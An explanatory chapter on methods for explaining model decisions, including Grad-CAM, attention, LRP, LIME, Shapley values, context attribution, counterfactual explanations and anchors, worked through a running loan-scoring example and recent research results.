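Each filter in a convolutional image network produces a coarse grid showing where in the photograph it responds. A *class activation map* weights each grid by how much the class score depends on that filter, adds the grids together and stretches the result over the photograph. If the score for "dog" depends heavily on a filter that responds to ears and hardly at all on one that responds to grass, the map highlights the ears.

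The original version takes the weights from the network's last layer, which works only if the network averages each grid and feeds the averages directly into that layer. Grad-CAM, a popular extension, gets each weight by averaging the gradient of the class score over the filter's grid, so it works with more kinds of network. It then sets negative totals to zero, which hides any evidence against the class. These maps are smooth and easy to read because they are blurred. In one common design, the last grids measure 7 by 7, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph. The loan model has no grid of positions, so it has no class activation map.

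Mattioli and colleagues note that Grad-CAM's creators justified it by how well its maps locate objects. This test is reasonable if the network relies on the object. But if it recognises cows by the grass around them, a faithful map would mark the grass and fail the test.

### What a mark leaves out

A mark shows which part of an input influenced the output, but not which property of that part mattered. A bright patch on a zebra's flank could mean that the model used the stripes, the colour or the outline. Similarly, our applicant can't tell from the −7.5 beside "self-employed" that self-employment lowers the score only in combination with a long loan.

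Marks are also a poor guide to what a large change would do. A second lender uses the formula 50 + 20*a* − 7.5*t* + 7.5*e*, which has no interaction. Our applicant again scores 35, and integrated gradients from (0, 0, 0) again gives (0, −7.5, −7.5), so the two marked applications look identical. But asking for a short loan would raise the applicant's score to 65 with the first lender, which would approve the application, and only to 50 with the second, which would still refuse it.

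The plain gradient gives the same predictions for single changes as the earlier linear fit around our applicant, and it makes the same error when loan length and employment change together. Finding the effect of a large change requires making the change and running the model again.

### The dispute over attention

Most of today's language models are *transformers*, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, attention heads update each token's representation by mixing in information from other tokens. The *attention weights* set how much of each token goes into the mix. They are never negative and add up to 1, so they are easy to show by colouring the text, but the coloured text may not explain the model's output.

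*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) recounts the main objections to using attention weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that the weights correlate poorly with gradients, and that one can often change them substantially without changing the output much. This can happen when two tokens carry the same information, because weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then give the same mixture as 0.1 and 0.9. A token can also have a large weight and carry nothing the model uses. Serrano and Smith found that the weights do predict the effect of setting them to zero, but that gradients predict it better.

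The best-known reply came from Wiegreffe and Pinter. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), they treat attention as one plausible explanation without claiming it is the only one, and propose testing whether a pattern of weights is plausible under the model. The two sides disagree more about what an explanation must do than about the facts. If an explanation must identify the tokens the output depends on, raw attention weights are not enough.

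Another problem is that after the first layer, each position holds a mixture of several tokens, so attention to a position is no longer attention to one token. *Attention rollout* tries to correct for this. It averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, to represent the information that a token carries forward unchanged, and then multiplies the resulting matrices together. Rollout still ignores what the tokens contain. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, that attention-based methods of this kind typically aren't tied to a particular prediction.

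### Relevance propagation in transformers

An attention head multiplies attention weights by the information in the tokens, so anyone applying LRP must choose how to divide relevance between the two, as with the product *te*. In 2022, Ali and colleagues treated the attention weights as fixed and gave them no relevance. AttnLRP, a 2024 method by Achtibat and colleagues, gives the weights half the relevance, so some reaches the tokens that determined where the attention went.

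Arras and colleagues show that AttnLRP is gradient times input with a few corrections to how gradients pass through the network. The correction at each product halves the gradient. On the loan model, this turns (0, −15, −15) into (0, −7.5, −7.5) and removes the double counting. Their version ran roughly 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

They also tested the methods on a grammar task. A language model has to choose between the singular and plural form of a verb, and the right choice depends on the verb's subject, so a good explanation should highlight the subject. They used 29,000 real sentences and six models, and applied the methods to the difference between the scores of the two verb forms, only for sentences that the model got right. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject. ALTI-Logit, another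 method that divides up the output score, doesn't trace the contributions of some layers all the way back to the input.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT2-small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 70.5 | 88.4 |
| LRP, attention fixed | 68.8 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 86.7 | 69.0 |
| Gradient | 77.5 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
| Gradient times input | 29.2 | 26.2 | 36.5 |
| Random scores | 8.0 | 27.7 | 24.1 |

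No method does best on every model. The plain gradient, for example, ties for first place on BERT but barely beats chance on Llama, and Arras and colleagues say they can't yet explain why the model families differ so much. Even the best result in the study put only about 41% of the positive relevance on the subject. The test assumes that the models rely on the subject, so if a model got the number from another word, a faithful highlight would look wrong. The largest model tested had three billion parameters, and the ranking may not hold for the biggest current models. Repeating the test on the model to be explained would help in choosing a method.

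Transformers need separate information about word order. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) found that earlier versions of LRP drop the relevance that belongs to this information. They treat each input as a token together with its positions, pass relevance to both, and add the two shares. They compared their method with AttnLRP by masking tokens in order of relevance and tracking the model's output. On a version of Llama 2 trained to classify film reviews, one error measure fell from 7.63 to 6.52. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3 8B, another measure improved from 0.365 to 0.377, and on next-word prediction the gain was only about half a percent.

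Surprisingly, relevance from position alone did about as well as AttnLRP in many of these tests, which suggests that word order carries much of the signal. Bakish and colleagues claim a headline improvement of 51% on the small model Tiny-LLaMA, but in their results the position-only version improved by 51% and the full method by 39%. On image transformers, the full method did worse than AttnLRP in half of the tests that mask the most relevant parts first.

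### Marking the prompt behind generated text

A language model writes one token at a time, each a separate prediction, so any of these methods can mark the words that led to a given token. But users usually want to know which parts of the prompt led to a whole sentence or answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* identifies those parts using attention weights, which earlier studies had found unreliable.

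Cohen-Wang and colleagues observed that attention heads do different jobs. They gave a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, a report of an American football game and asked for the length of one kicker's shortest field goal. One head attended strongly to the numbers 27, 21 and 25, the lengths of his three field goals, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging over all the heads mixes the useful ones with the rest. Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient for each head. It removes random parts of 2,000 training prompts, 32 times each, and fits the coefficients to predict how the probability of the response changes. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but only has to be done once.

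AT2 needs no removals on new prompts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets of summaries and questions, using 400 examples from each. They also tested it on a reasoning model, tracing the model's answers back to the intermediate thoughts it had written. AT2 beat gradients and averaged attention, and did about as well as methods that repeat dozens of removals for every response. On Llama, it took less than half as long as a single run of the model. Attention weights evidently contain information about influence, but a reader can't extract it without knowing which heads to trust.

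AT2 finds text that *influenced* the response, which may not be text that supports it. A misread sentence can strongly influence a false answer, so users who treat the highlights as citations still have to read the highlighted text.

AT2 also requires access to the attention weights. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a score that requires only the model's probabilities. The score is based on how much each prompt token raises the probability of the response.

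Long answers cause a different difficulty, because the model also reads what it has already written. Suppose a language model processes our applicant's form and writes the note "Loan length doesn't suit employment", then "Refused". The note depends half on "long loan" and half on "self-employed", while "Refused" depends 90% on the note and 10% on "low income". A method that counts only the prompt's direct influence on "Refused" would give income all the credit. Tracing the influence back through the note gives 45% each to loan length and employment, and 10% to income.

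Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, automate this tracing with a method called CAGE. It takes scores from any attribution method, sets the negative ones to zero and scales the rest so that the influences on each generated token sum to 1. If *A* is the matrix of these direct influences and *I* is the identity matrix, then *A*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹ gives the total influence along all paths.

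CAGE was tested on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models, with five attribution methods. One test used arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences, and measured how many of the relevant sentences received a roughly equal share of the credit. CAGE raised this measure by 40% on average. Most of the gain came from methods that blank out or replace sentences. With Llama 3 8B, the score for blanking out sentences rose from 0.262 to 0.437, while the score for integrated gradients fell from 0.160 to 0.151. The measure assumes that the model relies on every relevant sentence equally, which nobody has shown.

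Walker and Ewetz's abstract presents the 40% as a gain in faithfulness. Their actual faithfulness tests removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. On these tests, CAGE improved the results by 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on two other datasets, and it scored best in every comparison in the main results. These gains are smaller than the 40%, but they are better evidence of faithfulness because the tests measure the model's behaviour directly.

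Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction and don't claim that it reproduces the model's internal computation. Setting negative scores to zero keeps the totals stable, but it also hides which parts of the prompt counted against the answer. If our applicant's form had mentioned a large deposit that made "Refused" less likely, CAGE would leave the deposit unmarked, just like a sentence with no effect.

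## Removing or altering parts of an input

The most direct way to find out whether part of an input mattered is to remove it and run the model again. If removing income from the input hardly changed our applicant's score, that would suggest income contributed little to it.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace this approach to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, a way of finding causes by comparing a case where some circumstance is present with one where it is absent. They identify 26 published explanation methods that work this way and show that three choices specify each one: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to examine, and how to summarise the results. They could build more than 60 further methods by recombining these choices, which are independent of each other.

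In practice, someone also has to decide what counts as a part, so the procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the input into parts, such as the entries on a form, the patches of a photograph or the sentences of a document.
2. Decide what takes the place of a removed part, because most models can't run with a gap in the input.
3. Run the model on copies of the input with different parts removed, and record its score, its decision or its error.
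4. Combine the recorded outputs into one number for each part.

Our applicant's form has three entries. Suppose the bank removes an entry by averaging the score over both of its possible values. Without loan length, the applicant's score is the mean of 35 (for a long loan) and 65 (for a short one), which is 50. There are eight ways to keep or remove three entries:

| Entries kept | Average score |
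|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Income | 50 |
| Loan length | 60 |
| Employment | 60 |
| Income and loan length | 50 |
| Income and employment | 50 |
| Loan length and employment | 45 |
| All three | 35 |

In a table for the decision, by contrast, the approval rate would be one half in every row except the last two, where it would be zero, because loan length and employment together determine the decision.

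### Removing one part at a time

*Occlusion* removes each part of the input in turn and measures how much the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used it to find out whether an image network recognised objects or relied on their surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph and made a heat map of the correct label's probability at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the network's top label became "tennis ball".

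Another of their photographs shows why it helps to measure the output directly. The strongest feature in one of the network's later layers responded to the lettering on a car, but the prediction was most sensitive to a wheel.

For our applicant, occlusion compares the last row of the table with the three rows that each lack one entry. Income gets 35 − 45 = −10, loan length gets 35 − 50 = −15, and employment also gets −15. The three values add up to −40, although the applicant's score is only 25 below the mean. Like gradient times input, occlusion counts the 15-point penalty twice, because removing either entry cancels it.

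Adding one entry at a time to an empty form has the opposite fault. Income again gets −10, but loan length and employment both get zero because neither changes the average by itself. The total is −10, which omits the penalty.

Occlusion can also understate the importance of part of an input. If a photograph shows two dogs, covering one leaves the other in view, so the probability of "dog" may barely change wherever the square goes. Both dogs would then look unimportant on the heat map. Covert and colleagues warn of the same problem with groups of correlated features, which can all get scores near zero even if together they matter a lot.

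The method's main advantage is that it needs few runs of the model, only *d* + 1 for an input with *d* parts and one replacement value per part. Methods that account for interactions between parts have to remove several at once, which takes many more runs.

### Fitting a line to altered copies

LIME removes random combinations of parts and fits a linear model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide a photograph into *super-pixels*, which are patches of similar, adjoining pixels. They make many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out and run the model on all of them. Each copy *z* gets a weight that shrinks with its distance *D* from the original *x*:

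π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / *σ*²)

The user sets *σ*, the width of the neighbourhood. LIME then looks for the linear model *g* with the smallest weighted error:

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*))²

Here *z′* is a list of ones and zeros that records which patches the copy keeps. To keep the explanation short, *g* may use only a fixed number of patches. Its coefficients are the attributions.

For text, the parts are words. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a prediction by a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. They found that the prediction depended on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that its accuracy didn't reveal.

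When LIME explains a table, it replaces a removed entry with a different value. Each entry on the loan form has only one other value, so the altered copies of our applicant's form are the other seven possible applicants. The fitted slopes depend on which of them count and how much:

| Cases used | Slope for *a* (income) | Slope for *t* (loan length) | Slope for *e* (employment) |
|---|---|---|---|
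| Our applicant and the three who differ in one entry | +20 | −15 | +15 |
| All eight, with each changed entry halving the weight | +20 | −5 | +5 |
| All eight, equally weighted | +20 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is the earlier linear fit around our applicant, with slopes per unit of *t* and *e* instead of per switch. When all eight applicants count equally, the opposite effects of loan length on the employed and the self-employed cancel out, so the choice of *σ* determines whether loan length appears to matter. Income does not interact with the other entries and keeps its slope of 20 in every row.

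Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well the linear model matches the original on the sampled copies and showing the user the result. This would be a useful warning about the equally weighted fit, which is 15 points off for every applicant and accounts for less than a third of the variation in scores. But the check would not reveal the error in the four-case fit, which is wrong only when loan length and employment both change.

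The random copies can also affect the result. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021) note in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* that explanations of black-box models vary with the sample of inputs. Two runs of LIME on the same form can produce different attributions, so it makes sense to repeat the procedure and see which attributions stay the same.

Removing parts of an input can't explain some of a model's behaviour, however many altered copies the program makes. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". Greying out patches won't show why, because the colour is in every patch.

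In the paper's 2016 timings, which used 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, and explaining one prediction of the image network Inception took about ten minutes. Hardware has improved since then, but an explanation still takes longer with more copies or a slower model.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. In an explanation, the members are the features, and the earnings are the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output. One starts with every feature removed, puts them back one at a time, and notes how much the output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when it is put back, over all possible orders.

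On our applicant's form, putting income back always lowers the average score by 10. Putting loan length back lowers the score by 15 if employment is already there and changes nothing if it is still missing. Employment comes before loan length in half of the orders, so loan length gets −7.5. Employment gets −7.5 for the same reason. The three values add up to −25, the difference between the applicant's score and the mean.

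In general, if *u(S)* is the output with only the features in the set *S* kept, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*u*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *u*(*S*)]

where the sum covers every set *S* that doesn't contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in it. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only division with four properties:

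- *Efficiency*: another name for completeness, so the values add up to the whole difference.
- *Symmetry*: two features that always make the same difference get the same value.
- *Dummy*: a feature that never makes a difference gets zero.
- *Additivity*: if a score is the sum of two other scores, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

These properties are enough to find our applicant's values without going through the orders. Because of additivity, we can treat 20*a* and 15*te* separately. Only income affects 20*a*, so it gets all 10 points lost in that term. Loan length and employment have equal roles in 15*te*, so each gets half of the 15 points lost there.

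Lundberg and Lee make a similar argument with a property they call *consistency*. If a model changes so that a feature makes at least as much difference as before in every combination, the feature's attribution must not fall. They show that any method that gives each part a number other than its Shapley value either breaks this rule or produces numbers that don't add up to the score being divided. This is a good reason to prefer Shapley values for dividing a score, but they don't answer every question, and there are theorems on what they cannot reveal.

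The credit each part gets also depends on how one divides the input. Suppose a text model outputs 1 if "not", "very" and "good" are all present and 0 otherwise. Each word gets a third of the credit. If a program treats "very good" as one part, that phrase and "not" get half each, so "not" gains credit only because the program merged the other two words.

The *Banzhaf value*, a related measure that gives every combination of the other features equal weight, partly avoids this. Each of the three words gets a quarter, and the merged phrase gets a half, the same as its two words had in total. But the three separate values add up to only three quarters of the output. Covert and colleagues think the more important property may depend on the use. The two measures give the same values for the loan form because no interaction there involves more than two entries.

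### The cost of all those combinations

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the output for every combination of features, and each added feature doubles the number of combinations, so most programs estimate the values from a sample. The simplest way is to try random orders of the features instead of every order, but a few orders give only a rough estimate. With a single order, the estimate for our applicant's loan length would be either 0 or −15.

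Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's linear fit produces exact Shapley values if one replaces its distance weights. In their method, *Kernel SHAP*, a copy that keeps *k* of the *d* features gets the weight

(*d* − 1) / [*C*(*d*, *k*) × *k* × (*d* − *k*)]

where *C*(*d*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features out of *d*. The weight is infinite for the complete input and for the empty one, which forces the fit to match both exactly. With ten features, a copy that keeps one or nine of them counts 70 times as much as a copy that keeps five. Nearly empty copies show what a feature does alone, and nearly complete ones show what it adds to the rest.

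For the loan form, the six rows between "none" and "all three" get equal weights, and the fit gives −10, −7.5 and −7.5. The equally weighted LIME fit gave loan length a slope of zero instead of −7.5 because the two methods replace values differently. LIME swaps "self-employed" for "employed", which reverses the effect of loan length, so its effects under the two employment values cancel. Averaging employment out only reduces the effect of loan length from −15 to 0, and the mean of those two effects is −7.5.

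Kernel SHAP can use a sample of the combinations. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared this kind of regression with sampling random orders on two decision trees, one that used 10 features and one that used 3 of 100. The regression's estimates were much more accurate. In the same comparison, the choice between these weights and LIME's significantly affected how credit for non-linear effects was divided among the features.

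TreeSHAP is faster for decision trees because it uses their structure to avoid going through every combination. Other methods train a second model to predict the explanation, so each new input takes a single run. Covert and colleagues expected more methods to do this, because removal-based methods are otherwise slower than gradient-based ones.

### What replaces the missing part

The simplest replacement is a blank, such as a zero in a table or a grey patch in a photograph. But a model may treat the blank as information. Setting our applicant's income to zero gives the model an income of zero instead of removing the income, as with the all-zero baseline for integrated gradients. No real loan has a length of zero, and although the formula happens to give a sensible score for that value, a trained network might not.

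Grey patches cause the same problem for image models. If a network was not trained on photographs with grey squares, a copy with one is off-distribution. When the probability of "Pomeranian" falls, part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar square rather than the loss of the dog's face, and Zeiler and Fergus's maps can't separate the two effects.

A blank works better if the model learned during training that it means "missing". Engineers can train the model with random features blanked out, or train a second model to imitate the first one's predictions when features are missing. But the bank then has to either change its model before explaining it or explain it through a copy that may be imperfect.

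A blurred patch looks more natural than a grey square, but blurring doesn't fully remove what was there. Covert and colleagues point out that a large shape, such as a mountain, remains visible.

**Averages.** Replacing an entry with its mean also takes little computation. Lundberg and Lee show that this can replace averaging the model's outputs only if the features are independent and the model is linear. In the loan example, length matters to the decision, since averaging the decisions for a long loan and a short one gives an approval rate of one half. But replacing length with the mean of long and short, *t* = 0, gives our applicant a score of 50 and still a refusal, so length appears to have no influence.

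**Draws from the data.** A program can instead fill each gap with values from real cases and average the model's outputs. Permutation importance also substitutes real values, by shuffling a feature across a dataset. When features are correlated, these substitutions can produce unrealistic combinations. For example, if a form includes age and years in work, some copies will describe a 19-year-old who has worked for thirty years.

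**Conditional draws.** To avoid impossible combinations, a program can draw the missing values only from cases that match the features it has kept. For the 19-year-old, it would draw the number of working years from people of about that age. Covert and colleagues show that only this approach respects both the laws of probability and the distribution of the data. It is hard to do well because there are rarely enough matching cases when a form has many fields, so programs have to approximate.

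Conditional draws can also give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose the loan form also includes the applicant's region, and that everyone with a low income lives in the north and everyone with a high income lives in the south. The formula doesn't use region, so with independent draws from the data, region gets zero. With conditional draws, knowing that our applicant lives in the north reveals a low income, which lowers the average score from 60 to 50. Once either income or region is known, the other adds nothing, so the Shapley values split the 10-point drop equally, giving −5 to each.

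Occlusion with conditional draws would give both zero, because each can be inferred from the other. Income can therefore receive −10, −5 or 0 for the same form, model and applicant.

An auditor might want region to get some credit even if the formula doesn't use it, because scores that track where people live could point to discrimination. But someone who wants to know what the formula uses should choose independent draws and accept some unrealistic applicants.

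A chart labeled "SHAP" may use either replacement method. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages, but according to Covert and colleagues, the software's default in 2020 was to draw from the data without conditioning. Whoever presents the chart should state which method it used.

**Generated content.** For photographs, a generative model can fill the gap with plausible content, which approximates a draw from the conditional distribution given the rest of the image. According to Covert and colleagues, this improved occlusion, LIME and a blurring method on numerous measures in a 2019 study by Agarwal and Nguyen. But the result then depends on a second model. If the program removes a dog's ear and the generator paints in another, the prediction will stay the same and the ear will seem unimportant.

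### Choosing a set of parts

Some removal methods select a small set of parts and mark only those. In a photograph, they search for the smallest region that keeps the model's score high, or for a small region whose removal lowers the score. For our applicant, "long" and "self-employed" form a set that guarantees refusal at any income. This set describes the decision better than three separate numbers do, and it is easy to show as a highlight.

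When several parts of the input carry the same information, these methods tend to mark only one, so a reader might wrongly assume that the others were irrelevant. The number of marked parts also depends on a setting that the user chooses.

### Which passages produced an answer

Language models often answer questions from documents that a search tool has put in the prompt. *Context attribution* by removal estimates how much each passage contributed to the answer. The program keeps the model's original answer *Y* fixed, deletes a passage *c* and computes how probable the same answer is without it. In the simplest version, the passage's score is

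log *p*(*Y* | all passages) − log *p*(*Y* | all passages except *c*)

If deleting a passage lowers the probability of the answer from 80% to 20%, the passage's score is log 4, or about 1.4. Scoring fifty passages this way takes fifty deletions, while computing exact Shapley values would require testing about a million billion combinations of passages.

Recent methods are designed to get more information from fewer runs. ContextCite (2024) uses LIME's method, deleting random sets of passages and fitting a linear model with few non-zero coefficients. AttriBoT approximates the scores from deleting one part at a time, but with less computation. TracLLM adds a search that lets it handle long documents. TokenShapley combines Shapley-style values with a search for similar cases to score individual tokens.

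*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses the results so far to choose which combination of passages to try next. The method is based on the problem of a gambler deciding which slot machine to play. On question-answering tests, it reduced the number of model queries by up to 30%, with attributions at least as good as those of existing methods. It needs only the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so it also works with models available only through a paid service, provided the service reveals those probabilities. The reduction is useful but modest compared with that of AT2, the attention-based method described earlier, which needs no deletions on new prompts once trained.

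Deletion works poorly when the input repeats information. If two passages both give the answer, deleting either one changes little. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, found signs of this with Qwen3-32B. When they kept only TracLLM's three highest-scoring passages, the model retained all of the accuracy it had gained from the full context. When they deleted those three and kept the rest, it lost only 44% of the gain, because much of the same information was available elsewhere.

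A language model may also have learned the answer in training. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a model answering that a programmer can use the command df.append() in version 1 of pandas, a data-analysis library. A passage in the prompt may support this, but if the model had already learned it, deleting the passage hardly changes the answer, so the passage gets a low score. A user might then discard the one passage they could use to verify the answer.

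To measure this effect, they further trained three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on cybersecurity texts. They asked 1,987 multiple-choice questions, with three passages from those texts and three from texts that the models had not been trained on. They compared the scores for ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley before and after the extra training.

After training, the scores fell for every method except TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal states instead of the probability of the answer. The rankings also changed. Agreement between the rankings before and after training was between 0.34 and 0.56, on a measure where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.3.

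Trinh and colleagues consider these attributions unfaithful, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned its contents. But if the model no longer needs the passage, a low score accurately describes the effect of deleting it. The experiment is better evidence that removal scores shouldn't be used to decide which passages support an answer, since a relevant passage can score low.

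They also tested whether the scores could reveal which passages the models had learned in training. If deleting a relevant passage barely matters, the model might already know it. They used this idea to label passages, but no method got more than 52% of the labels right, and guessing would get 50%. The methods were not designed for this task, so a poor labelling rule could be partly to blame. For the two smaller models, however, no threshold on the scores separated the two kinds of passage better than chance.

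A simpler approach is to ask the model whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) used removal to test what such a report depends on. A language model keeps a *cache* of intermediate results for the text it has processed. After the model had answered, they altered or deleted the cached results for the document and then asked where the answer had come from. Across four models on a controlled factual task, this never changed the report.

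The report did change when Afendulev and colleagues copied in the stored results for the question and answer from another run with exactly the same wording. It then matched the run that supplied the results, even though the document was the same as before. The report therefore depends on results stored when the model produced the answer, not on rereading the document. Those results may well record the true source. But on the two smaller models, shifting the stored results in a chosen direction reversed at least 98.9% of the reports, so a report can be wrong while the document and the answer stay the same.

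## Finding the smallest change that alters the decision

Removing part of an input shows how much the output depends on that part, but our refused applicant probably cares more about what would have to be different for the bank to approve the loan. A counterfactual explanation is an altered copy of the application that the bank would have approved. Either a short loan or employment would have brought the score to 65 and won approval, while a high income would have raised it only to 55.

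### Searching for the nearest approval

With eight possible applicants, anyone can find these changes by reading down the table. Most models have far too many possible inputs for that, so a program has to search. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, set up the search as a variation on training. Training adjusts a model's weights until its outputs fit the data. Their method keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead. Given an original input *x* and a target output *y′*, it solves

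min over *x′*, max over *λ*: *λ* × (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first term penalises missing the target, and *d* is the distance from the original. The program solves for *x′*, raises *λ* to penalise misses more heavily, and repeats until the output is close enough to the target.

The answer depends heavily on how one measures distance. Suppose the target is 60 and the distance is the sum of the changes in *a*, *t* and *e*. The nearest solution is then *a* = 1.25, an income beyond "high" that no applicant can have. Income looks cheap to change only because of the lender's coding, which also distorted the gradients. Wachter and colleagues correct for such differences by dividing each change by the feature's *median absolute deviation* (MAD), the typical distance of its values from their median:

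*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ*ₖ* |*xₖ* − *x′ₖ*| / MAD*ₖ*

The MAD is 0.5 for income and 1 for the other two features, so setting *a* to 1.25 now counts as a change of 2.5. Setting *t* to −2/3 counts as a change of only about 1.7 and also brings the score to 60, but no loan has a length of −2/3 either.

Wachter and colleagues ran into the same problem with a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their entrance-exam score, earlier grade average and race. They asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. Some of the first answers set race, coded as 0 or 1, to a fraction or a negative number. They fixed this by running the search once with race held at 0 and once at 1, and keeping the closer result. With an unweighted distance, one student needed a grade average of −1.6. With the weighted distance above, the answers left grade averages alone but changed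 exam scores and, for both Black students, changed race to white. This showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

Allowing only real values causes another problem for the loan model. A high income gives 55 and a short loan gives 65, so both miss the target of 60 by five points, and both changes have a weighted distance of 2. The formula therefore scores them equally, although only one gets the applicant a loan. To explain a decision, it is safer to look for the nearest input on the other side of the threshold than to aim for the threshold itself.

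### Changes that a person could make

A useful counterfactual changes few features. Measuring distance as the sum of absolute differences tends to leave most features unchanged, whereas using squared differences favours small changes to all of them. The values should also be plausible, so Wachter and colleagues restrict each feature to its range in the training data. This still permits unrealistic combinations, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of work experience.

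If an explanation is meant to help someone get a better outcome, which researchers call *recourse*, the person must also be able to make the change. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) gives examples of constraints a lender could build into the search. Nobody can choose a different age. A person without a savings account must have a savings balance of zero. If the length of someone's account history grows by five years, so does their age. Subject experts can state such rules in ordinary language, and a programmer can turn them into equations.

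Even with these constraints, there is often more than one answer. A program can start the search from several random points and keep the different solutions it finds. Wachter and colleagues recommend showing several, since the nearest one may involve something the person can't change. Our applicant can change the decision by asking for a short loan or by getting a job, but not by doing both. An employed applicant with a low income who wants a short loan scores 35, the same as our applicant's original score. The bank therefore has to present the two changes as alternatives.

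A counterfactual also can't show that a model ignores a feature. In the law-school example, the counterfactuals for white students did not change race, although the network used it.

### Contribution to the score and power over the decision

The counterfactuals for our applicant seem to contradict the Shapley values:

| | Income | Loan length | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | −10 | −7.5 | −7.5 |
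| Score if only this feature changes | 55 | 65 | 65 |
| Decision if only this feature changes | Refuse | Approve | Approve |

Income contributes most to the low score but is the only feature that can't reverse the refusal. The applicant needs 25 more points to reach the threshold, and a high income would add only 20. A short loan would add 30, because it replaces a 15-point penalty with a 15-point bonus. How much a feature contributed to a score and whether changing it would alter the decision are separate facts, and a person can't work out one from the other.

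Lenders often choose the reasons they send to refused applicants by taking the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. Cheon and colleagues call these "reasons without recourse" when changing the listed features wouldn't help. They describe one person whom a credit model refused. Some of the four features with the largest SHAP scores, such as age, could not be changed, and changing any one of the others alone would not have led to approval. Only monthly income and having multiple credit lines could have reversed the decision by themselves, and neither was among the four.

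Cheon and colleagues propose a *responsiveness score*, the share of a person's possible changes to one feature that would lead to approval. Our applicant's scores are 0 for income, 1 for loan length and 1 for employment, which reverses the order of the Shapley values. Because the score counts every possible change equally, employment scores as highly as loan length, even though finding a job is much harder than asking for a shorter loan.

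If every feature scores 0, the applicant may need to change several features at once, or the decision may be fixed whatever they do. For instance, if the bank raised its pass mark to 70, no single change would get our applicant a loan, but a high income and a short loan together would score 85. In an example of a fixed decision, Cheon and colleagues construct a small dataset in which most people over 60 failed to repay, with or without savings. The most accurate model for that data refuses everyone over 60, so an older applicant is refused however much they save. This applicant could still be given an ordinary list of reasons that includes low savings. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the list in such cases and notifying the developers or a regulator.

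### Rules that keep a decision in place

An *anchor* answers the opposite question from a counterfactual. It is a rule about an input that keeps the decision the same, almost regardless of everything else. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, describe such rules with two numbers. If *f* is the decision and *z* is a randomly altered input, the rule *A* has

precision = P(*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) | *A* holds for *z*)

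coverage = P(*A* holds for *z*)

Precision measures how reliable a rule is, and coverage measures how often it applies. For our applicant, the rule "long loan and self-employed" has a precision of 100%, because the bank refuses everyone who fits it. It covers two of the eight possible applicants, or 25%. The rule "low income" covers four, but the bank approves two of them, so its precision is 50%. A rule that matches all three of our applicant's entries also has a precision of 100%, but it covers only one applicant in eight, or 12.5%.

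The method looks for the rule with the widest coverage whose precision is very likely to be at least a chosen level, typically 95%. It starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, testing each candidate on altered inputs and running most of the tests on the leading candidates. If it kept only the best candidate at each step, it could go wrong on the loan model. All three single conditions have a precision of 50%, so the program might happen to choose "low income", then have to add both of the others and end up with the three-part rule. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore keep ten candidates at each step. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the standard software looks for the shortest rule rather than the widest one, since short rules usually cover more.

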